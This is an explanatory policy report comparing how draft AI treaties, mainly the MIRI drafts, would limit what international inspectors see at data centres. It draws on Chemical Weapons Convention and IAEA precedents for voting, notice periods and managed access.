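# Managed access and confidentiality limits on inspectors in draft AI treaties

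## What inspectors could expose, and which draft treaties would send them

Since 2023, several groups of researchers have drafted treaties that would limit the development of the most powerful AI systems. The more detailed drafts would send international inspectors into data centres to check whether states are complying. An inspection thorough enough to establish this may also expose what the state, or the company that owns the site, has most reason to hide. Arms control has faced this conflict for decades and usually handles it through managed access, which means negotiated limits on what inspectors see and do at a site. These limits are meant to protect secrets while still letting inspectors determine whether the state is complying.

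The two fullest texts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, whose staff think that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. The MIRI book draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, came out in September 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The MIRI report draft followed in November in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which rebuilt the text around a coalition led by the United States and China. The report acknowledges, among other drawbacks, that its plan "risks leaking sensitive information due to verification".

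### What there is to see at an AI site

A modern AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. Scher and colleagues put the count at hundreds of billions to trillions. Developers set the weights by training the model. To train a language model, a computer starts with more or less random weights, takes in a piece of text, predicts what comes next, measures its error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Nobody can look at the finished weights and say why the model behaves as it does, but anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it.

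Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash. A late checkpoint is nearly as useful as the finished model. After pre-training, the long first stage, engineers adapt the model to its intended use in shorter rounds of post-training. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions.

Large-scale training happens in data centres, which house specialised chips along with power, cooling and a fast internal network that lets thousands of chips work on one model. Both MIRI drafts measure computing capacity in equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100, and place every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) under monitoring. They measure training by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Both ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and bring runs between 10^22 and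 10^24 under review. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower figure and two years to reach the upper one, so the review would cover universities and mid-sized companies as well as the largest ones.

### The secrets, and who would want them

Model weights are the obvious target for theft. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, so a thief could carry away on a pocket-sized drive what the developer spent a fortune to produce. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) also warn in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, that attackers who obtain a model's code, weights and training data can strip out its safety filters and train it further for harmful work. Those with a motive to steal a model therefore include rival companies, rival states, and criminals who could never have trained one like it themselves.

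A treaty would probably raise the value of stolen weights. According to the MIRI book draft, 50 to 100 models had already passed its 10^24 limit by mid-2025. Developers have publicly released the weights of many of these, so there is nothing left to protect in those cases. But once the limit took effect, nobody could lawfully train another model of that size without a special exemption, so the number of closed models would be roughly fixed.

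Training methods and code leak differently, because a reader can remember them. An engineer who spends an afternoon with a rival's training code may remember the one trick that matters, and searching the engineer on the way out would not prevent that. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. On the same estimate, a single invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2, or around two years of ordinary progress. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead over China at around seven months. At a factor of three a year, a trick that halves the computation equals about seven and a half months of progress, roughly the whole lead.

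Both MIRI drafts restrict research into more efficient training, since efficiency undermines any limit based on the number of operations. Yet they also oblige states to submit all the training code for every run under review. The inspectorate (the international body whose staff carry out the inspections) would therefore read a large share of the know-how that the treaty is meant to contain.

Training data may hold secrets belonging to third parties. The notes to the MIRI book draft mention personal and health information, classified data, trade secrets and banking records. A competitor would learn from the data what a developer chooses to train on, which is itself a trade secret of some value. An intelligence service would want the records themselves, and a publisher that suspects a company of training on its books would want a list of what the data contains.

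Inspectors could also expose customer data, which arrives after training, whenever somebody uses the model. A data centre that serves a chatbot processes what its users type, such as draft contracts, medical symptoms and unreleased software. A foreign intelligence service might want this data even without the model, and so might the customers' business rivals. An inspector checking whether the chips are doing inference or forbidden training doesn't need the data, but it passes through the same chips.

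Chip and network layouts may be the most dangerous information to hand over. Under both MIRI drafts each state would file a register of its larger clusters, renewed at least every 90 days, with the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and the connections between them. A cloud company could use it to learn how a competitor builds its clusters, and a military planner could use it to choose targets. The MIRI book draft acknowledges the military risk in its annotations, which note that Iran agreed in its 2015 nuclear deal to run its centrifuges at only two sites, Natanz and Fordow, and that Israel and the United States struck both in June 2025. The same draft authorises military action against AI hardware as a last resort, so a state that doubts its partners' good faith will read the register as a target list. Still, rivals have exchanged such lists before. The START I treaty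 of 1991 included a classified agreement under which Washington and Moscow gave each other coordinates and site diagrams for their strategic arms.

Inspectors could also expose military and intelligence workloads. Armed forces and spy agencies run large computers for purposes that often have nothing to do with training AI, and MIRI's drafters expect that they may want no monitoring at all. Even modest facts could matter here. A patient observer might learn something from a jump in a site's power use in the week before an operation, without anyone seeing the code. A rival state would benefit from this information, and in a treaty between rivals, that state may well employ the inspector.

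### The inspectorates that serve as models

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Its inspectors measure uranium and plutonium at declared facilities and compare the results with the operators' records. The MIRI book draft lists over 700 declared facilities, monitored between visits by more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Routine inspections cover only places that the state has declared. A state may add an Additional Protocol, based on a 1997 model text, to its existing agreement. The protocol gives inspectors complementary access, which is the right to visit other places to look for undeclared material.

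The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which has been in force since 1997 and now has 193 member states. Its staff verify the destruction of stockpiles and of weapons factories, of which states have declared 97. They also visit ordinary chemical plants, which usually have no weapons but do have recipes to protect. The convention's strongest measure is the challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice, usually because one member state has requested it against another, called the inspected state. The rules for challenge inspections include managed access, and the Additional Protocol has its own version for complementary access.

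Both MIRI drafts lean on these two bodies for precedent, but the parallel is weaker on secrecy than on institutions. A nuclear inspector mostly wants to know how much material there is and where it went, while the operator's secrets mostly concern how the equipment works, so with some care the inspector can check the first without learning the second. In an AI data centre, the proof of compliance and the secret are often the same file, such as the code that would show whether a developer used a forbidden method. The owner may never notice that code has been copied, because the original stays in place, whereas plutonium has to be physically removed. Measurements from outside the building, such as power draw, heat and network traffic, avoid some of these problems. Scher and colleagues think these measurements give only clues, and that reasonable assurance would take some combination of cameras,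 devices on the chips and inspectors in the room.

### The drafts and their inspectors

The MIRI book draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The agency's structure follows that of the OPCW, with a conference of all members, an Executive Council of 15 states, and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General. Its staff would be diplomats and technical experts from the member states. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies offers the text as an illustration, and its drafters say they are not well versed in international law. They leave most of the detail to annexes, which they do not write out in full. This is a significant gap for secrecy because treaties tend to put confidentiality rules in annexes, as the CWC does with managed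 access in its Verification Annex.

The MIRI report draft has the same aim but differs on who inspects. Its Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body (CTB) sets standards, receives declarations and coordinates, but member states carry out monitoring and inspections with their own staff, including intelligence services. Chinese officials would therefore be on site to review a training run in California, and American officials to review one in Hangzhou. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account from May 2026, calls challenge inspections "neutral examinations", a generous description because the two main rivals control them. The arrangement could still be defended on the grounds that two powers that distrust each other may trust their own inspectors more than an international office, and neither would have to worry about which other government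 had influence there. A version of the report by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) appeared under the same title in July 2026 in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on AI safety and ethics.

Both follow an earlier text, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, which Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed in 2023. It would have regulated AI systems above 10^21 FLOP and banned those above 10^24. Members would have reported their own large concentrations of chips. The treaty did not create an inspectorate, but members would have promised to negotiate in good faith over an international agency and a protocol for independent evaluators to investigate inside their borders.

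Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work at the Existential Risk Observatory, ended their March 2025 review by proposing a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would let developers train models above a threshold only while auditors found the risk acceptable. The auditors would be AI safety institutes, which Britain, the United States, Japan and others have set up as public bodies to test AI systems, or similar public bodies. They would have "grey or white box" access to a model's inner workings, possibly including its weights. There would also be routine or challenge inspections of sites, perhaps under an international institution, to reduce suspicion between states.

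Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) instead proposes a single joint project to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, through which states once jointly ran communications satellites. The appended treaty would let members train models above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI limit, only with the project's approval and under oversight. The text does not specify who the overseers would be or whether they could enter a building.

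Finke's paper, from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, analyzes when the limits in such a treaty should loosen, and contains no treaty text. It recommends letting a state withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. A partner whose inspectors had been reading training code could then become an open competitor again within about four months.

| Text | Who would inspect | Access to sites or models | Confidentiality |
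|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI book draft | ISIA staff | Yes, to sites, code, data and checkpoints | Yes, a general duty to protect secrets |
| MIRI report draft | Officials of member states, with the CTB as coordinator | Yes, to the same things | Yes, but the United States and China receive everything |
| Miotti and Wasil | Nobody yet | A promise to negotiate | None; the preamble favours privacy-preserving checks on hardware |
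| Scholefield and colleagues | Safety institutes; perhaps an international body for sites | Yes, to sites and model internals | None |
| Forethought | Not specified | None | None |
| Finke | Not applicable | None | None |

Only the two MIRI drafts have a confidentiality clause. The omission may not be careless in every other case. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons also left the details of inspection to later agreements between each state and the IAEA, and a short founding text may be wise to do the same. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty may also provide some protection that its provisions don't mention. Scholefield and colleagues report the view that safety institutes might be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from their own countries, and would then have to recognise each other's results. No foreigner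 would then have access to the weights, but every other state would have to trust the home institute's findings.

Forethought's note does not discuss the risk that an overseer could learn too much on a visit. This omission is harder to explain, because the note does address theft. It proposes encrypting the weights and splitting them among the founding members, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of those members agreed. The treaty text does not include this proposal. The note considers only the danger that a member could seize the model or an outsider could steal it.

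### Where diplomacy stands

Researchers wrote all of these texts, and no government has adopted any of them. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024), which Scholefield and colleagues describe as the first legally binding international treaty on AI, sends no inspectors; its members report on their own measures. Talks between the United States and China in autumn 2026 concerned the notification of AI incidents, which doesn't require either side to admit inspectors. In the steps MIRI sketches towards its treaty, secure channels between officials and advance notice of major training runs come early, and joint trials of verification methods come later.

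Scher and colleagues still write in the 2026 version of their report that the political will for such an AI agreement does not exist, and Finke says efforts towards one are at a very early stage. Finke also gives a reason this could change. States accepted IAEA inspections, which they might otherwise have thought too costly or too intrusive on their sovereignty, because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. If Finke is right, how much a government lets inspectors see will depend a good deal on how much it fears the risks of AI, and the confidentiality clauses will have to be acceptable to governments that are only moderately afraid.

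## Who can order an inspection, who can block it and how fast it starts

A government's first protection against inspectors is a say in whether they come. Both MIRI drafts cover this in the third paragraph of Article X, in nearly identical words. The book draft's version, If Anyone Builds It's *Article X*, allows a challenge inspection of a suspected site "upon credible information about dangerous AI activities". Any member may request one, and the Executive Council may also act without a request if the inspectorate's Information Consolidation division finds something suspicious in the declarations, intelligence and whistleblowers' tips it collects. The council can then ask for more information, propose an inspection or drop the matter.

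Once the council calls an inspection, the inspected state has 24 hours to open the site. Until then, foreign officials may monitor the site and check any people or vehicles leaving it. The inspected state and the requesting state must both approve the inspection team. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, though the council can change that number.

Neither draft defines credible information, so a satellite photograph of new cooling equipment might qualify, and so might an anonymous email. In practice, the council will decide what is credible by voting, which makes the number of votes required very important.

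*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, already provides for continuous on-site verification at every declared cluster, so the power to order an inspection would matter most at undeclared sites.

### How many states have to agree

The draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It creates a 15-seat council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold permanent seats but have no veto, and the other ten seats go to states elected for two-year terms. Article X requires a majority of the council to approve an inspection, which means eight votes even if only ten members, the quorum, attend. An absence or abstention therefore helps the accused state. Article III specifies only "a majority", which could be read generously as six votes out of ten. Nothing in the draft stops an accused state with a seat from voting on its own inspection, and the United States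 and China would always have seats.

This rule protects states from a lone accuser, because a government that wants to inspect a rival's data centre has to persuade seven others that it has a case. But votes will follow alliances as well as evidence. A violator could escape inspection if seven allies voted no or stayed away, and a state without allies could be inspected on thin evidence.

The report draft requires consensus, and MIRI's summary of May 2026 keeps that rule. As long as the council consists of the United States and China, either can veto an inspection on its own territory or an ally's. Other members may request inspections, and the council may invite them to its discussions, but they cannot vote. They therefore have almost no protection, since they would have to open their sites whenever the United States and China agreed. Any state later admitted to the council would also get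 a veto.

The veto can be defended because both powers might refuse to sign without it. The report draft also gives each of them other ways to check on the other, through its intelligence services and its own inspectors at declared training runs, and each would draw conclusions if the other refused an inspection. But the veto seems odd because the United States would need China's consent to inspect a Chinese data centre, but not to attack one under Article XII of the same draft. That article lets a member with credible evidence of a forbidden project attack it as a last resort without a prior vote, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards.

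Scher and colleagues say they modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that convention's council votes to stop an inspection, not to approve one. Under *Article IX*, any member may demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory. The Director-General checks that the request is in order, and preparations begin. The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires three quarters of all its members to find the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

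Under this rule, stopping an inspection would take 12 votes on the book draft's 15-member council, where only 13 members could vote if both parties to the dispute had seats. On the report draft's two-member council, if one member accused the other, neither could vote and the inspection would go ahead. The inspected state would therefore have almost no chance of keeping inspectors out and would have to protect its secrets through managed access after they arrive.

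The Additional Protocol requires no vote on inspections because they don't depend on one state accusing another. Under Article 4 of the model text, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), the IAEA decides where to seek complementary access. It may visit selected places on declared nuclear sites to check that they hold no undeclared material, and it may go elsewhere to resolve a question or inconsistency in what the state has reported. It may not check the state's information "mechanistically or systematically". Rival states can't order a visit, but they can give the agency a tip. Every state has to trust the judgement of the agency's staff, which would be a lot to ask of the United States and China in an AI treaty.

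### How much warning the state gets

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has the slowest timetable of the three. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, Part X of its Verification Annex, requires that the inspected state get at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives at an agreed point of entry. Within 24 hours of the team's arrival, the inspected state must either accept the site perimeter proposed by the state that requested the inspection or propose a wider one that contains it. It must bring the team to the perimeter within 36 hours of arrival. If the two sides still disagree, they can negotiate there for up to 72 more hours, after which the inspected state's proposed perimeter applies.

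These periods add up to 108 hours after arrival, which is also the final deadline for letting the team inside. The inspection may then last 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines the 84 hours as starting when the team gets access to the site and excluding time spent on briefings.

Declared chemical plants have less time. The state must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours of its arrival, and the team normally enters after a briefing and discussion of at most three hours. With the 12 hours' notice, that makes 39 hours, compared with 120 for an undeclared site. The sites most likely to hide something therefore get the most time. The drafters allowed this because an undeclared site may be a military base or a laboratory with secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and nobody has agreed in advance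 what inspectors may see there.

The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice in writing, with its reasons and the activities it plans. If its inspectors are already visiting a site, they can ask to see another place on that site at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* gives the same periods. When the agency has found an inconsistency, it must let the state explain before asking for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Visits take place in working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, so notice on a Friday evening would usually mean entry on Monday.

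The IAEA must give a state at least 24 hours' warning, while the MIRI drafts give the state at most 24 hours to comply. That limit starts only when the council calls the inspection, and neither draft sets a deadline for the council to decide. The book draft has a rule that members seek consensus for 24 hours and then vote, but it appears among the provisions on technical changes, and it's unclear whether it covers inspections.

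A member could also begin with the dispute procedure in Article XI, which gives the other state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to answer it. Scher and colleagues halved the CWC's ten-day limit for an answer and say that even five days may be too long. A member may skip this procedure and go straight to the council, and probably should if it fears a cover-up.

The CWC does more to limit advance warning. An accuser must name the state in its request but can withhold the location until shortly before the 12-hour notice. The Director-General then tells the council and the accused state the location at the same time. An accused state with a seat on the council might learn early that it was under suspicion, but not which site to clear of evidence. Under the MIRI drafts, the council must weigh the evidence before it votes, which it can hardly do without knowing the site. In the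 report draft, the United States or China, if accused, would be one of the two members weighing that evidence.

### One suspected data centre

Suppose an intelligence service suspects that a warehouse holds 2,000 undeclared H100s, worth about $62 million. Running at half their rated speed, as Scher and colleagues assume when estimating the cost of training runs, these chips would reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in about twelve days. The table lists hours from formal notice. The CWC figures are based on the shortest notice allowed and a state that takes all the time it is permitted.

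| Hours after notice | MIRI drafts | CWC | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Surveillance and exit checks may begin | State learns the location | State receives written reasons |
| 2 | | | Earliest normal entry if inspectors are already visiting the site |
| 12 | | Team lands | |
| 24 | Deadline for entry | State must start logging vehicles that leave | Earliest entry in other cases |
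| 48 | | Team reaches the perimeter and watches the exits | |
| 120 | | Deadline for entry | |
| 204 | No limit on length of stay | Inspection ends unless the state extends it | |

In every column, the best evidence would be gone within the first hour. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer even a trillion-weight checkpoint in under half an hour, and a model trained on this cluster would probably be smaller. Foreign officials at the gate would not see the transfer, because the data would leave by cable. If the operators had encrypted their disks, they could make the rest unreadable in seconds by destroying the key.

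Two thousand H100 chips, at the usual eight per server, fill 250 servers, which would make several lorry loads. A crew would struggle to disconnect and remove them all in a day. Under the MIRI drafts, officials could stop the lorries on the way out if some officials were close enough to arrive in time. Under the CWC, the crew would have a full day before anyone had to record what left, and another day in which the only record might be the state's own.

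Exit checks work for large objects. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an article by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari that Uppsala University published in June 2026, looks to past arms control for lessons about AI inspections. It describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left.

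Under the CWC's deadlines, the operators might not have to interrupt their work. The cluster would complete about two fifths of a 10^24 run in 120 hours, so a run that was 60 per cent complete when the notice arrived could finish before the inspectors entered.

These deadlines make more sense for chemistry. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors take wipes and samples of air, soil and waste water at the perimeter. Analysts can then look for degradation products, the substances a chemical leaves as it breaks down, which five days of scrubbing may not remove. An erased disk leaves no comparable trace, so inspectors who reached the warehouse late would have to rely on heavy power cables, cooling equipment, electricity bills and the staff's memories. They might well show that somebody had run a large cluster there, but they could hardly prove what it had trained.

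Shortening the wait from five days to one would therefore mostly help prevent the removal of hardware. To protect data, a treaty would have to order the site to stop computing and preserve its disks from the moment of notice. Article X of the MIRI drafts contains no such order. The IAEA's two-hour rule would also leave enough time to erase data, but little time to empty a hidden hall next to a declared one. A similar rule would suit data centres where inspectors already work.

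The MIRI exit checks also put secrets at risk. The CWC exempts people and private passenger cars leaving the site from searches, and it allows only managed access to other vehicles. The MIRI drafts allow checks on "any people or vehicles". The broader scope makes sense when the evidence fits on a drive in somebody's pocket, but a search of engineers going home could extend to their phones and laptops. The officials who carry out the checks need not belong to the team that the inspected state has approved. The report draft requires only that they come from a member state, which could be home to the company's main foreign competitor.

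### Rejecting an inspector

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), states approve inspectors long before anyone makes an accusation. The inspectorate circulates a list of names, nationalities and qualifications. According to the CWC's *General Rules of Verification*, a state then has 30 days to refuse anyone on the list, without giving a reason. A later objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once a state is notified of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from that team. If its refusals leave too few inspectors to do the work, the Director-General refers the problem to the council. For a challenge inspection, the Director-General also excludes nationals of both the accusing and the accused state.

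The MIRI drafts require both the requesting state and the inspected state to approve the team, and they call for the inspectorate to work with members to keep lists of approved inspectors. They don't specify whether a state can withdraw its approval once the council has called an inspection. If it can, a state with something to hide could use up its 24 hours by rejecting one inspector after another. If approval is final, the lists would work much as they do in The Hague. The approval rule is also written for inspections that a state has requested, so it is unclear who would approve the team in the requesting state's place when the council acts on the inspectorate's own analysis.

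The accuser's right to approve the team has some value in AI, because a team without the right expertise could miss a violation and the accuser would have to accept the result. But the accused has more to fear from expert inspectors, because they can remember a rival's methods. States may also have few experts to choose from. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with perhaps $500,000 to $3 million for a senior engineer at a leading AI developer. They also think that the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment already drives expertise away. In AI, the obvious next employer for a departing inspector would be the kind of company they used to inspect.

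### Discouraging false accusations

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes it easy to start an inspection and relies on consequences afterwards to discourage abuse. The accusing state must say which rules it thinks the other state has broken and provide the information behind its concern. After the inspection, the council considers whether the accuser abused its right and, if so, whether it should pay some of the cost. Every member state receives the final report, so a government that sent inspectors to a factory with no violations would have to explain itself in public.

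The MIRI drafts screen inspection requests almost entirely in advance, through the requirement of credible information, the council's vote and the limit of 20 inspections. Article X sets no penalty for a baseless request. A member could complain under Article XI, which covers any concern about how the agreement is working, but the text has no provision for billing the accuser. In the report draft, the two founders have almost no need for a penalty because each can block an inspection in the vote, but a smaller country has more reason to want one.

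The annual limit is the same for a country with one large data centre as for a country with hundreds. The CWC's articles on challenge inspections contain no such cap. A government that had received its twentieth visit by September would know that no more could come before the new year unless the council raised the limit. The book draft lets a majority of the council do that, but the report draft requires consensus, which would let the United States or China block an increase as well as an inspection.

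The IAEA protects an inspected state by giving it written reasons and a chance to explain, since there is no accuser to penalise. The text in the NPT Briefing Book also bars the agency from drawing any conclusion about an inconsistency before the state has had a chance to explain it.

### A right that nobody has used

In nearly three decades, the OPCW has never carried out a challenge inspection, though there have been plenty of accusations. The United States has accused other members of violations, and Cuba has accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay. No accuser requested an inspection, even though the council would have had little power to stop one.

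The threat of inspection may deter some cheating, but that doesn't explain why governments that believed a violation had taken place still didn't request an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that members don't use this right when a great power backs the violator, because some state has to make the accusation and face the consequences.

The treaty text suggests further reasons a state might not request an inspection. An accuser has to share its information, which may expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. It may prefer to ask for clarification first, as the convention encourages. It also has to consider that a violator with five days' warning could remove the evidence, then present the inspectors' failure to find anything as proof of innocence. These reasons could all apply at once, and none has much to do with how the council votes.

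The MIRI drafts partly avoid this problem, because the council can act on the inspectorate's own analysis and no single government has to make the accusation. But members still have to vote for the inspection, and voting to inspect a powerful state is not much easier than accusing it. Under the CWC, a single government can request a challenge inspection, yet none ever has. The book draft requires eight governments to vote yes, and the report draft requires the two most powerful states to agree, even when one of them is the suspect.

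Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose inspections that don't depend on one party accusing another. Their article came out of a two-day workshop in April 2026, for which they drew on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an institution 47.4 per cent of the time, about ten times the rate in two-party treaties. Both MIRI drafts follow this precedent, since the report draft is an agreement between two powers that inspect each other and the book draft is a wide treaty with its own agency. The figures cover what diplomats have agreed to, not whether the inspections caught cheating.

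The database also shows that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The proposal builds on this by having a new organisation continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports and cloud services, along with data that operators volunteered. An unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, without one state having to accuse another. This would remove the political obstacle. It would also save time, because inspectors could set out before any council had met.

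It would also weaken the protection against unfounded inspections. A government that makes an accusation risks its reputation and perhaps has to pay, but nobody is held responsible for a false alarm. False alarms could also be common. If a country had 500 monitored sites, each sending one reading a day, and one reading in 5,000 set off an alarm by mistake, false alarms would bring inspectors about 36 times a year, nearly twice the MIRI limit. A rival might tamper with a meter to get its inspectors into a site. A military computing centre might set off the alarm just before an operation, when its owners would least want inspectors there.

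A treaty could keep some of the protection by letting an alarm replace the accuser but changing nothing else in the procedure. The state would get a few hours to explain the reading, and the council could still stop the inspection under the CWC's three-quarters rule. However, an operator who knew the trigger level could try to stay below it, and a hidden site would send no readings. Inspecting a hidden site would depend on the inspectorate noticing missing chips or extra electricity use, or on a government being willing to make an accusation.

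## What inspectors may see inside a site

Inspectors who have the right to enter a site must still agree with the inspected state on which rooms they enter, what they open and what they measure. The CWC and the Additional Protocol both handle this through managed access, but with different standards. The CWC requires the state to make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying, while the protocol requires that inspectors still be able to reach a credible conclusion.

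### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

A challenge inspection starts with a briefing, in which site staff explain the layout and give the inspectors a map or scale drawing that shows every structure. The inspected state may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the accusation. The inspectors then write a plan of the areas they want to enter and what they want to do there, and show it to the state. The state can propose changes at any stage, which the inspectors must consider but don't have to accept.

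Under Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, the inspected state can't keep inspectors out of the site entirely. The two sides negotiate how far the inspectors may go into each building, which samples they may take, and what the site's staff will do or hand over. The state must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to any constitutional rules on property and searches, and it may take measures to protect national security. It may not use these exceptions to conceal a violation, but this rule is hard to enforce because inspectors can't tell why the state has screened something off without seeing what is behind the screen.

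The annex also lists measures that a state may take to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and a state can propose others. The right-hand column of the table below describes what each measure would do in a data centre.

| Measure in the CWC | Effect at a chemical site | Effect at a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Removing sensitive papers from offices | Hides recipes and customer lists | Hides printed designs, but few of the secrets are on paper |
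| Covering displays, stores and equipment, including computers | Hides machinery whose design is a trade secret | Hides custom hardware, and possibly the chips that inspectors came to count |
| Logging off computers and turning off data displays | Costs the inspectors little | Removes the evidence of what the chips were doing |
| Testing samples only for listed chemicals or their breakdown products | Hides everything else in the sample | Would need a test that reports only whether forbidden work took place |
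| Random selective access: inspectors choose a set number or share of buildings, or of things inside a building | Leaves most of the site unseen | Works in much the same way for cabinets of servers |
| Admitting only single inspectors to some areas, in exceptional cases | Fewer people see the secret | Fewer people see it, but one expert may be enough to carry it away |

Covering or switching off computers barely hinders a chemical inspection because most of the evidence is in tanks, pipes and drains. If a data centre applied both measures in full, inspectors would see little except halls of covered, switched-off computers.

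A state that covers something must make every reasonable effort to show inspectors in some other way that what they couldn't fully see has nothing to do with the alleged violation. The annex suggests lifting part of a cover, or letting inspectors look into a room from its doorway. If this doesn't satisfy them, they can't force their way in, but their report has to assess how much access and cooperation they received and how far it allowed them to do their job. The other members can then draw conclusions from a refusal. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives states a right as well as an obligation to demonstrate compliance, so a state facing a false accusation can presumably insist on showing evidence that nobody requested.

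The annex also restricts the inspectors. They should begin with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable, and they may not seek or record information clearly unrelated to the accusation, or keep irrelevant material. The weak point in this protection is the observer whom the accusing state can usually send. The observer can enter the site only as far as the inspected state allows, but can contact their own embassy throughout the visit, and the team must keep them informed of its findings. In an AI inspection, the observer could be a specialist from a rival's leading laboratory, who could still learn the team's findings the same day if kept out of a room.

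### Managed access under the Additional Protocol

Article 7 of the IAEA's model protocol lets a state request managed access to stop the spread of information that would help someone make nuclear weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information. The agency must then make arrangements with the state. These may not prevent inspectors from doing what is necessary to provide "credible assurance" that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, or from resolving a question about the state's declarations.

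National security is not on the list, although some of it would fit under physical protection. The first ground has a counterpart in AI. If a treaty restricted research into efficient training, its inspectorate would itself want to keep training methods from spreading, even among its staff. The inspected state and the inspectors would therefore want some of the same information screened from view.

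The protocol also limits inspectors to a list of permitted activities for each kind of place. On a declared nuclear site, they may look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and apply seals. At certain other declared locations, such as factories that make nuclear equipment, they may also examine production and shipping records. At a place the state has not declared, they may at first only take environmental samples, and may look around only if the samples do not resolve the question. Looking around includes taking photographs, according to the IAEA's 2016 guidance for states.

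If a state can't give access to a location outside its declared nuclear sites, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means, for example at a neighbouring location. The CWC has a similar rule. On a declared site, the protocol lets the state ask for managed access but not offer a substitute for entry.

A standard based on credible assurance is stricter than one based on effort, because a state could do its best and still fail to provide that assurance. It is also vaguer, because the protocol doesn't define credible assurance, and the agency and the state may disagree about whether a particular screen prevents it. Disputes involving Brazil in 2004 and Iran in the summer of 2015 show how such disagreements can develop, although neither formally tested Article 7, because Brazil had no Additional Protocol and Iran was not applying one at the time.

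### Brazil's centrifuges at Resende

In 2004, Brazil's state nuclear fuel company was preparing to open a uranium enrichment plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges do this by spinning uranium gas at high speed, and pipes connect them into cascades that pass the gas from one machine to the next. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to the level most power reactors need, which is up to 5 per cent uranium-235, or to the level typically used in a bomb, which is about 90 per cent.

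Brazil had put up panels that hid the centrifuges at its enrichment plant from IAEA inspectors. The government argued that the navy had developed an unusual design that visitors might copy if they saw it. Inspectors examined the arrangements in October, and the two sides reached an agreement in November. Brazil kept the centrifuges covered but let inspectors see more of the pipes, valves and connections around them. The plant opened in 2006.

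The agency could accept this because its main method doesn't depend on seeing the machines. Inspectors divide a plant into zones and measure the nuclear material that enters and leaves each one. If 100 kilograms of uranium go in and only 95 come out, they know that 5 kilograms are unaccounted for. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets a state ask for a special zone around a commercially sensitive step. Inspectors do need to see the pipes, because an operator could otherwise add a hidden connection and feed undeclared uranium through the cascade without upsetting the balance of the declared figures.

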